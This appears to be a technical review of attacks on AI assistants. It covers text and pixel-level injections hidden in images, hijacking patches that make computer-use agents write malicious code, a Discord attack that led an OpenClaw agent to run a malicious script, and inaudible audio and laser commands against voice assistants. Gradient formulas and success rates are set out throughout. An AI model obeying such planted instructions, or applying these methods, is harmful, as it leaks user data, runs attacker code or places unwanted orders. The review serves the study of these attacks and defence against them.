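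Comparisons between models mostly suggest the opposite. In the cancer study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o identified the organ about equally well (80% and 79%), but the attack success rate was 40% for Claude and 67% for GPT-4o. Recognising organs isn't the same as reading words, but the result suggests that accurate image recognition alone doesn't make a model follow planted instructions. The three open models in *Repeat-After-Me* made the attacker's tool call in 85 to 100% of cases, at least as often as any of the commercial ones. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), text planted in surgical videos reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 74% to 22% for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

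The claim therefore holds for models that previously couldn't read or follow the text at all. Once a model can do both, its vulnerability depends more on whether it treats words in a picture as a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro may read well but follow such text too readily, since it followed faint lines that almost matched the page, while GPT-5.5 and Claude didn't. The experiment doesn't show whether those two models failed to read the lines or read them and continued with the user's question.

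### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Text in a photograph can make GPT-4-turbo print a fixed string instead of its normal answer. This doesn't show that the same text could make a product send an email, which would also require a correct tool call and perhaps the user's approval. An attack that makes the model give a wrong dog breed or diagnosis needs no tool call, but the answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. In a hospital, the attacker would also have to alter the image before the model received it, and a doctor might still look at the scan.

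*Repeat-After-Me* comes closer to a harmful action because it required a working tool call. But the researchers put the image in the user's message, where a model may give its contents more weight. They expect the attack to work less well when a tool returns the image, as can happen when an agent fetches it, but they didn't test this.

Researchers tested a simulated version of OpenClaw, an AI agent, connected to a Discord chat channel. The attacker was an untrusted member of the channel who tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files, which it loads at every launch. Text messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A text message with an image worked in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one such image and message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

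That result doesn't necessarily contradict the tests in which models followed text more readily than images, because the image came with a message that tricked the model into treating what followed as coming from the agent's owner. The text-only attempts also started from a different kind of message, a fake conversation that led up to the command, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

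## Laboratory attacks with altered pixels

An attacker who knows a model's weights can choose the words the model should produce and calculate small pixel changes that make those words likely. This works very reliably on the model used for the calculation. The same image is much less certain to work on another model, which matters a great deal for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because their weights are secret.

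### How to calculate the changes

Researchers had used altered pixels to fool image classifiers for years before the method was applied to assistants. In 2023, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh et al.) and *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong et al.) did so. A classifier returns a single label, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, so the attacker has to make every token in the target sequence likely.

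The attacker starts with an ordinary image $x$, whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and a target output of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The attacker then looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the lowest value of

$$L(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x+\delta,\; q,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

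Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next target token $y_t$ given the altered image, the user's question $q$ and the earlier target tokens. Because of the minus sign, the loss $L$ is low when the target is likely, and it would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target. The condition on the right limits the change to each red, green or blue value to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

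The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the formula averages over a set $Q$ of sample questions. If the set is large and varied, the image may also work with questions that aren't in it.

To reduce the loss, the attacker repeats one small step, often thousands of times:

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ contains one number for each colour value in the image, showing how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Subtracting this step moves each colour value in the direction that makes the target more likely. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$ and keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. Finally, the attacker rounds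 the values to whole brightness levels to produce a valid image file.

### Why small changes are enough

A simplified model shows how changes this small can have a large effect. Suppose the model calculates a score by multiplying each colour value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the changes then push the score up, and together they raise it by

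$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| .$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n$ = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. Changing one value alone would raise the score by only about 0.00003.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks a certain word, a rise of 4.7 multiplies those odds by about 110. This would raise a word's probability from 1% to more than 50%.

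Random noise of the same strength, such as the grain in an ordinary photograph, would do almost nothing, because about half of the changes would push the score down, largely cancelling the others. If every weight were 0.001 or −0.001, random changes of 8 levels would typically move the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the calculated changes.

A neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. The attacker also recalculates the gradient after every step, so the approximation only has to hold for one step at a time.

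### Instructions that last through a conversation

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open models that each connect an encoder to the chatbot Vicuna. In their simpler attack, the user asks the model to describe an image or a sound and gets text that the attacker wrote, such as a phishing message.

In their other attack, which they call dialog poisoning, the altered image makes the model's first reply contain an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. The image has to control only that reply, because a chatbot receives its earlier replies as part of the input for each new one, and the model keeps following the instruction for the rest of the conversation.

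The researchers found two ways to word that first reply. In the first, the model outputs the marker that normally opens the user's turn, followed by the instruction, so the instruction seems to come from the user. A product could filter out the marker. In the second, the model writes that it will always follow the instruction, as if it had decided to itself. Either way, the user can read the instruction in the reply and may become suspicious.

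Models could still recognize what the altered images showed. For example, LLaVA could answer questions about one picture while following an instruction to keep mentioning a cow. An attack that destroyed the picture's content would be easier to notice, because the assistant would describe something that wasn't there.

PandaGPT also accepts sound, and the same calculation works on a recording's samples instead of an image's colour values. One altered recording made the model output a phishing message, and another made it mention Italy in its replies. Researchers have since tried perturbations on models built specifically for speech, which a later section covers.

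Two simpler approaches failed. The researchers wrote instructions on images and added spoken commands to recordings, but neither LLaVA nor PandaGPT followed them. This fits the later finding that small models in the LLaVA family ignored printed instructions that a much larger version obeyed. The researchers also tried to alter an image so that the encoder's output would match the numbers the language model uses for the words of an instruction. But the encoder and the language model were trained separately and represent things differently, so no image came close enough. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole image or recording into a vector the size of one text token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

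Bagdasaryan and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. They don't report success rates, and they put no limit on the size of the changes. Every conversation in the experiments also began with a request to describe the image or sound. The examples show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether a user would notice that an image had been altered.

### Success rates for image hijacks

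Bailey and colleagues measured what the earlier examples had left open. They attacked a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters. They imagined an assistant that could read private data and send emails, and tried to make the model do four things:

- output a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website
- repeat the user's text inside a correctly formatted command to email it to the attacker
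- comply with harmful requests, which is a jailbreak
- answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome

For the fixed sentence and the leak, the researchers calculated each image using 52,000 written instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. For the jailbreak, they used harmful requests instead and tested each image on 100 others. The table shows how often each attack worked, depending on the largest change allowed to any colour value.

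| Largest change | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 levels | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 levels | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 levels | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32 levels | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

The results in the first two columns are impressive because the researchers counted only exact matches for the fixed sentence and, for the leak, only well-formed commands containing the user's text. The jump between 2 and 4 levels is also striking, but it doesn't prove that smaller changes can never work, because the researchers stopped each calculation for the fixed sentence after at most 12 hours on one graphics card.

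The false fact about the Eiffel Tower was much harder to plant. The researchers say that all four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time and needed only small changes to the image. But in this attack, the best image with a limit on its changes succeeded no more than 70% of the time, and its limit was 64 levels. The researchers also tested this attack on only 20 questions.

The Eiffel Tower attack needed a different target because nobody can write out in advance every answer that depends on where the tower is. The researchers gave the model a typed prompt containing the false claim and recorded the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token. They then calculated an image that produced similar probabilities without the prompt. With the best images, the model answered related questions as if the claim were true, naming the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

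An attacker may control only part of the model's visual input, such as one picture on a web page. A square patch covering 7% of the image, always in the same place, made the model produce the fixed sentence 95% of the time but leak the user's text only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image to produce the sentence reliably. Letters and objects became visible in these movable patches, so the calculation had apparently produced something like readable text. The patches kept working after the researchers added a lot of noise or compressed the image heavily.

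Bailey and colleagues also tried text attacks on three of the tasks, adding 32 optimised tokens to the end of each question. The text attack produced the fixed sentence and nothing else in 13.5% of cases, and never leaked the user's text correctly. This supports the idea that being able to adjust an image in fine steps helps an attacker. But the gap between the image and text attacks in producing the fixed sentence is smaller than it looks, because most of the text attack's failures contained the whole sentence followed by stray tokens.

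### Patches that hijack an agent operating a computer

An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots, so an attacker can reach it with a picture that the user never uploads. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, hid pixel changes in a desktop background and in a picture on the social network Bluesky. Each altered patch covered about a seventh of the screen.

The attack has to survive more processing than in the LLaVA experiments. The agent takes a screenshot, and a screen parser finds the buttons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them. The agent then shrinks the annotated screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model with the list. The attacker can't calculate gradients through the parser, so the researchers ran it first and calculated the perturbation on the annotated screenshot. They checked that the parser put no boxes on the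 patch and replaced the shrinking step with an approximation that gradients could pass through.

The researchers wanted the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision to write a complete malicious program. One program of 33 tokens overloaded the computer, and another of 52 tokens opened a pornographic website. A single wrong token could break either program, so they continued the calculation until the model gave each token a probability above 99%. If the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and each correct token had a probability of exactly 99%, it would write the longer program correctly only about 59% of the time ($0.99^{52}$).

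A patch calculated for one task and one screen always worked for that task on that screen. It often worked for other tasks too, but never on other screens. Moving a few desktop icons was enough to make it fail.

The researchers then calculated patches on 12 tasks and 12 screens at once, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. The table shows the range of these patches' success rates in conditions that the calculation hadn't included. In the middle column, the model always picks the most likely token. In the last column, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

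| Test | Most likely token | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New tasks, screens and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New task and screens, after the agent has taken several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The model received between 3,900 and 6,200 tokens of text with each screenshot, and the patch overrode all of it. But the test conditions made the attack easier, because the altered post always came first in the Bluesky feed and no icon ever covered the patch on the desktop. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the exact program, since the agent's software runs any code the model writes in the right format.

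They allowed changes of up to 25 levels, far more than Bailey and colleagues needed for a fixed sentence. They faded the perturbation towards the edges of the desktop background, which lowered the average limit to about 3 levels, but didn't do this for the Bluesky picture. They don't report asking anyone whether the altered pictures looked normal.

They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the picture, spreading the attack from one agent to the next like a computer worm, though they didn't build such a worm.

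### Why the images usually fail on other models

The results so far depend on having the weights of the target model. When Bailey and colleagues calculated an image on LLaVA, it never made BLIP-2, another open model, produce the fixed sentence, and the reverse also failed. They then calculated one image on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which means the fixed sentence had become more likely.

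A patch can fail even on a model closely related to those it was calculated on. Aichberger and colleagues calculated one on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, including the 90-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. It worked at least 91% of the time on each of the three, but never on the 90-billion-parameter model without that tuning.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether these attacks transfer between models. The researchers used more than 40 open models, built from various encoders and language models, and calculated images to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was calculated on, usually within 500 steps. None worked to any useful degree on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language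 model with the original. Images calculated on eight models at once worked on all eight but not on the rest.

The researchers then looked for conditions under which transfer does happen. They attacked one of four models that had started out identical but were trained on partly different data. On the other three, a score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. They also attacked a model early in its training and tried the image on later versions of it. After three times as much training, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

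When the researchers calculated one image to attack eight very similar models together, it worked almost perfectly on most of the similar models they had left out. It had no effect on one model that began with the same parts as the others but was trained differently. Its developer had first trained the small network between the encoder and the language model on its own, and then trained it together with the language model.

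Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image offers too many possibilities. An attack that adds 20 tokens of text has roughly $10^{100}$ possible combinations, while a 512-by-512 image has about $10^{1,900,000}$. With so many options, an attacker can exploit peculiarities of the models used to compute the attack, without having to find a weakness that all models share. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which fits this explanation.

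Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation, in which transfer depends on whether an attack targets the data that all models receive, such as words, or a model's own internal representation of that data. To test this, they built attacks on the internal representations of image classifiers and text-only language models. These worked on the attacked model but didn't transfer, although ordinary attacks on both kinds of model often do. Attacks on internal representations did transfer between vision-language models when the models represented images similarly after the small connecting network. This would explain why training that network differently blocked transfer completely in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues.

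Both explanations could be partly right. Neither implies that transfer is impossible, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim it is. They tested jailbreaks, which have to overcome the model's safety training as well as make it produce the right words. An attack that only has to produce a harmless sentence might transfer more easily, though Bailey and colleagues' attempt to produce a fixed sentence didn't transfer either.

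### Matching what the encoder sees

The attacks above require the complete model, because the attacker computes a gradient from the target words back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Another approach uses only encoders. The attacker picks a target and changes the image until an encoder gives it nearly the same numbers, or features, as the target. The attacker hopes that other companies' encoders will also give the image and the target similar features, and that the language models behind them will respond to the image as they would to the target.

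Researchers first used feature matching to make a model mistake one photograph for another. Bailey and colleagues pointed out that this changes how the model identifies the image, whereas a prompt injection has to convey an instruction. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using a picture of words as the target.

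They used three publicly available encoders from the CLIP family. CLIP's training gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors, so an attacker can compare an image with both pictures and text. If $x'$ is the altered image, $g$ a picture of the target words in white on black, and $p$ the same words as text, the main part of what the researchers maximised is

$$\cos\big(f(x'),\, f(g)\big) + \cos\big(f(x'),\, h(p)\big),$$

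where $f$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A further term compares the altered image with $g$ patch by patch. The formula contains no user question and no language model, so the attacker doesn't have to guess either.

Ding and colleagues combine readable text with calculated noise (an adversarial perturbation). They first print the target words faintly across the middle of the image by shifting the pixels inside the letters by 16 levels, then add the noise. The program adjusts the size and angle of the words as it runs. Together, the words and the noise never change a colour value by more than 16 levels.

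Ding and colleagues tested the attack on four commercial models. In one task, the model had to describe an image, and the attack was meant to make it recommend searching for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the other, the model had to answer a science question about an image, and the attack was meant to make it answer "None of the above". The table compares the attack with the better of two earlier feature-matching methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which they adapted to use the same picture of words.

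| Model | Recommendation: new attack | Recommendation: best earlier method | Wrong answer: new attack | Wrong answer: best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 42% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

These figures come from 100 images per task. When the researchers repeated the first task with 1,000 images, leaving out Claude, the attack succeeded in 65% of cases on GPT-4o, 54% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini.

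### How strong the evidence for transfer is

The wrong answers are the best evidence that altered images can control closed models. A language model scored each output from 0 to 1 for closeness to the target, "None of the above", and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. On GPT-4o, 82% of the answers passed and the average score across all answers was 0.82, so nearly every success must have been a complete match. The researchers don't report how often the models gave the target answer for the original images. It was probably rare, because several weaker attacks with the same target produced that answer in at most 3% of cases.

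The recommendations are less convincing. On GPT-4o, 74% of the outputs passed, but the average score was only 0.34. The passing outputs averaged at most 0.46, even if every failure scored zero, so the model usually didn't produce the exact sentence. An output might have passed by describing the photograph and mentioning the words in it, which would mean the model read the words without following them as instructions.

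It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the faint lettering. Without it, the success rate for the recommendation on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%, so the calculated noise accounts for much of the effect. The researchers say the lettering had little influence by itself unless the user asked about text in the image, but they give no figure. In Zhu's test on a different model, text this faint often worked without any calculated noise.

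Matching the image to a picture of the words mattered most. Without this step, the rate fell to 22%, while dropping the comparison with the written text only reduced it to 70%. This suggests that the attack makes the encoder's output for a photograph resemble its output for a sign, and that the language model then processes it like any other text in an image. The noise may even contain faint traces of letters, as Bailey and colleagues' movable patches did.

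Claude's low rates could mean that it detected the words but didn't follow them, or that it never detected them. Ding and colleagues also counted how often a model's description of the altered image resembled its description of the plain picture of words, which measures whether the model detected the words more than whether it followed them. Claude's descriptions did so 8% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. So the attack probably failed mainly because Claude's encoder didn't pick up the words, and Claude might do worse against an attack calculated on encoders more like its own.

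The comparison between methods also needs some caution. Ding and colleagues report that M-Attack and FOA-Attack succeed more than 90% of the time at the task they were designed for, which is making a commercial model describe a different photograph. The inventors of these attacks might have adapted them to words more successfully than Ding and colleagues did. Ding and colleagues also incorrectly write that Bailey and colleagues failed to force a specific sentence when they limited the size of the changes. That attack failed only when the limit was 2 levels or less.

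These results are consistent with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the two studies used different methods and had different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues matched outputs and sought useful answers to harmful requests, while Ding and colleagues matched features and sought a short harmless phrase. Together the results suggest that an image calculated to force a particular output rarely transfers, but one calculated to resemble words to several encoders can transfer to some commercial models. Measuring how much the method itself matters would require testing both methods on the same models with the same goal and measure of success. Matching an image to written text alone is not enough, since an earlier method that did so had a success rate of at most 10% on any of the four commercial models.

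### What white-box results say about products

A white-box attack is a realistic threat to a product that runs an open model unchanged, and Bailey and colleagues point out that many applications use open models. The attacker still has to know or guess which model the product uses and how it prepares images, although Aichberger and colleagues showed that an attack can work even when some of the surrounding software changes.

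A company that trains an open model further may accidentally break existing attacks, as failed transfers between versions of the same model suggest. But this protection isn't dependable, because an attacker who can guess roughly what the company did could train several similar versions and attack them together, which worked well for Schaeffer and colleagues.

White-box results are only indirect evidence about closed models. Every open model that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked had images that could jailbreak it, so it would be surprising if GPT or Claude had none. But an attacker has to find such an image without access to the model's gradients, and the experiments on open models don't show how hard that is.

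Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would be serious if hundreds of millions of people used agents, because it would compromise hundreds of computers. This estimate treats success as a matter of chance, but in their tests the patch worked nearly every time on the models it was built for and never on the one it was not built for. The number of people at risk would therefore depend mostly on how many use an agent with one of the targeted models, and could be far higher or lower than the estimate.

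None of these experiments took over a finished commercial product. Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA write a command to send an email, but it was not connected to an email program. Ding and colleagues' images affected commercial models, but only changed what they said. If those images work by resembling printed words, they should do roughly no better than a clearly printed instruction with the same wording. In *Repeat-After-Me*, ordinary printed requests for a tool call mostly failed on commercial models.

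## Hidden commands against earlier voice assistants

Before language models, assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant turned speech into text and matched the text to actions they could perform, such as placing a call or unlocking a door. They listened constantly for a wake phrase and treated whatever followed it as a command. An attacker only had to get the right words into the transcript, without having to make a model follow one instruction over another.

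The main papers on these attacks appeared between 2016 and 2022, so the success rates they report are for old devices and software. But some of the weaknesses were in microphones and loudspeakers, which newer assistants also use.

### Broadcasts that set off devices in homes

In January 2017, a television newsreader reported that a six-year-old girl had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the ingredients*, several Amazon Echo speakers picked up the broadcast and started to order the same things. The article doesn't say whether any order went through.

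Burger King did this on purpose three months later. In its 15-second advertisement, an employee speaks Google's wake phrase and asks what the Whopper burger is (Kell, 2017, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, phones and smart speakers around the country responded by listing the ingredients, and the advertisement was probably the first to trigger such devices deliberately. The company controlled only a sound in the room, much as an attacker using indirect prompt injection controls only the material an assistant reads.

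The same day, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that Google had apparently registered the sound clip, so its speakers still answered people who asked the same question. Google already did this for its own commercials. The method only works against recordings that Google knows about.

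These incidents are the best evidence that devices in ordinary homes carried out strangers' commands. They were also easy to notice, because everyone in the room could hear the command. Researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could give commands that people nearby wouldn't notice.

### Speech that machines understand and people don't

Speech recognisers of that period cut a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduced each frame to a few numbers describing its main frequencies. They ignored the rest of the sound, including details that help people make out words. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues exploited this difference in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). They calculated the numbers for a clear recording of a command, then built a new sound from those numbers and added noise. They adjusted the settings until the command seemed unintelligible to them but the recogniser still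 produced the right words. The attack needed only black-box access to the recogniser.

The researchers played the resulting audio to Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 about three metres from the loudspeakers, with background noise. Online workers, who could replay the recordings, tried to write down what they heard. The table shows how often the phones recognised each command and how often the workers understood it.

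| Command | Clear speech: phones / people | Distorted speech: phones / people |
|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 90% / 89% | 95% / 22% |
| Switch on airplane mode | 75% / 69% | 45% / 24% |
| Call the emergency number | 90% / 87% | 40% / 94% |

Overall, the phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands, compared with 85% of the clear ones. The distorted emergency call command failed because people understood it much better than the phones did. The researchers had wrongly judged it unintelligible, and suggest the phrase may also have been too familiar to disguise. The phones stopped recognising speech beyond 3.5 metres.

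With white-box access, the researchers could disguise a command almost completely. They attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, by calculating a sound directly from its statistical model. They gave each speech sound about four frames instead of the usual dozen or so, which was enough for Sphinx but too short for people to follow. Their program also played the sound repeatedly through a loudspeaker, recorded it and corrected the errors, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognised the command in 82 of 100 attempts, while only one of 377 transcriptions by people had the right meaning.

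That test took place in a quiet room, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker used in the calculation. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues later designed distorted commands that did not depend on a particular model, microphone or loudspeaker (*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, 2019).

### Commands inside songs

Carlini and colleagues' white-box commands sounded like white noise, and they left open whether an attack could sound like music. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, showed that it could, at least against Kaldi, another open-source recogniser. Kaldi's neural network estimates which small unit of speech is most likely in each frame. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to a song $x$ that makes this sequence of units match the sequence for a command:

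$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert g(x+\delta) - b \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta(t)| \le l .$$

Here $g$ gives the most likely unit in every frame, $b$ is the sequence for the command, and $l$ limits the change at any moment. The change to the song is an adversarial perturbation, like the altered pixels in the previous section. To make it work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, the researchers added random noise to the song during the calculation.

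Researchers hid 12 commands in 26 songs. When they gave Kaldi the files directly, it recognised every command, and the changes had at most 4% of the song's power. For the attack over the air, they played songs through three loudspeakers and recorded them with an iPhone 6S 1.5 metres away. Kaldi's success rate on those recordings ranged from 60% to 96%. The researchers define this rate as the share of words recognised, not the share of complete commands.

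The over-the-air changes were also substantial. At the reported signal-to-noise ratios of 1.3 and 1.7 decibels, they had about 70% as much power as the song itself. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these versions, though many blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio. None of them could identify a word of the command.

Some songs also worked on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company, although the researchers had created them using Kaldi. Two commands succeeded every time on both products tested, while a third succeeded 66% of the time on one and never on the other. No song worked on DeepSpeech, a recogniser with a different design. The researchers also played a song from YouTube and broadcast one by radio, and iFLYTEK's typing app transcribed the hidden command on a phone. Many of the commands were addressed to Google or Amazon devices,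 but Yuan and colleagues report no test on Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant.

### Ultrasound that becomes speech inside the microphone

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and a voice assistant's hardware is supposed to filter them out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got around the filter by using a flaw in the microphone circuits that come before it. An ideal microphone produces a signal proportional to the incoming sound. A real one also adds a little of the sound's square:

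$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2(t).$$

Suppose the attacker wants the microphone to record a tone of frequency $f_m$. They play an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, called the carrier, and make its strength rise and fall at the rate $f_m$:

$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1+\cos 2\pi f_m t\big)\cos 2\pi f_c t .$$

If $f_m$ is 400 Hz and $f_c$ is 25 kHz, this sound contains only three frequencies: 24.6, 25 and 25.4 kHz. Nobody can hear them, and the filter removes them from the first term of the output. The second term contains the square:

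$$s_{\text{in}}^2(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos 2\pi f_m t\big)^2\big(1+\cos 4\pi f_c t\big).$$

Everything multiplied by $\cos 4\pi f_c t$ lies near 50 kHz, so the filter removes that as well. Expanding the rest leaves

$$B\left(\tfrac{3}{4} + \cos 2\pi f_m t + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos 4\pi f_m t\right).$$

The constant makes no sound. The next term is the 400 Hz tone the attacker wanted, and the last is an unwanted 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong. The filter keeps both tones because they are audible frequencies. A spoken command consists of many tones, so it comes out somewhat distorted but still recognisable.

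Real circuits don't follow this formula exactly. On a Nexus 7 tablet with carriers below 23 kHz, the researchers found that the unwanted tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz were stronger than the 400 Hz tone. Squaring alone can't produce the 1,200 Hz tone. The best carrier frequency therefore varied from device to device, and an attacker would need to study the target device model first.

The attack worked to some extent on all 16 device models tested, which covered seven recognition systems including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. The researchers counted a command as successful only if the system recognised every word. The attack worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Echo, but only up to 18 cm on an iPhone 7 Plus and 10 cm on an Audi car. An iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake phrase, from 2 cm away. An Apple Watch recognised a command to switch on airplane mode every time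 with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

Song and Mittal, working independently at Princeton, reached somewhat greater distances. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports 100% success on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres. Playing the ultrasound louder extends the range only up to a point, because the attacker's loudspeaker has the same kind of flaw as the microphone and starts to make the command audible. Another group spread the signal over many small speakers to reduce this leakage. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), their attack reached Alexa and Google Now from up to 7.6 metres.

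### Laser light that the microphone records as sound

Light can travel much further than ultrasound and can pass through windows. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at the opening of a microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded voice. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if someone had spoken.

The researchers opened a microphone to find out why it responded to light. Light on its chip created a current that the circuit treated as sound. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that responds to sound, still produced one. They suspect that the light made the membrane vibrate.

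The researchers tested 17 devices with four commands and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. US rules limit consumer laser pointers to 5 milliwatts. The table shows some of the results.

| Device | Least power needed at 30 cm | Range at 60 milliwatts | Range at 5 milliwatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | at least 50 m | at least 110 m |
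| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | at least 50 m | at least 110 m |
| Echo Dot, third generation | 9 mW | at least 50 m | not tested |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | 20 m | not tested |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | 10 m | not tested |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | 5 m | not tested |

The 50 and 110 metre figures are the lengths of the corridors, so the real limits may be higher. In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away. The command worked through a closed, double-glazed window.

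An attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit a tiny opening. The researchers aimed with a telephoto lens and a tripod. The owner might also notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply. Infrared light would leave no visible spot, but for safety reasons the researchers tested it only at about 30 cm.

### An Echo that obeyed itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo carried out commands in audio files it was playing. The attacker had to get the device to play a file but no longer needed a loudspeaker or laser near the victim, because the Echo's own loudspeaker delivered the command to its microphones.

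The researchers made an Echo play commands to itself, which let them control household appliances, buy unwanted items, tamper with linked calendars and eavesdrop on the user. They report that the Echo carried out such commands correctly 99% of the time. A second flaw, which they call Full Volume, doubled the recognition rate on average. An Echo should be able to reject commands it plays itself more easily than a stranger's, because it has an exact copy of the sound it is playing.

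### How far the defences held

In April 2017, neither Google Home nor Echo could tell voices apart, so a television could operate them. By the time of the laser tests, both could, but the feature was off by default and served mainly to personalise what the speaker offered each user rather than to keep strangers out. When Sugawara and colleagues switched it on, the speakers refused purchases requested in an unknown voice but still unlocked doors.

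Phones and tablets checked for the owner's voice by default, but Google's and Apple's assistants applied this check only to the wake phrase. Sugawara and colleagues trained four devices on a woman's voice and tried 18 synthetic English voices from an online service. On each device, at least one synthetic voice passed the check, and a man's voice could then give the command. In their earlier work on ultrasound, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could wake it.

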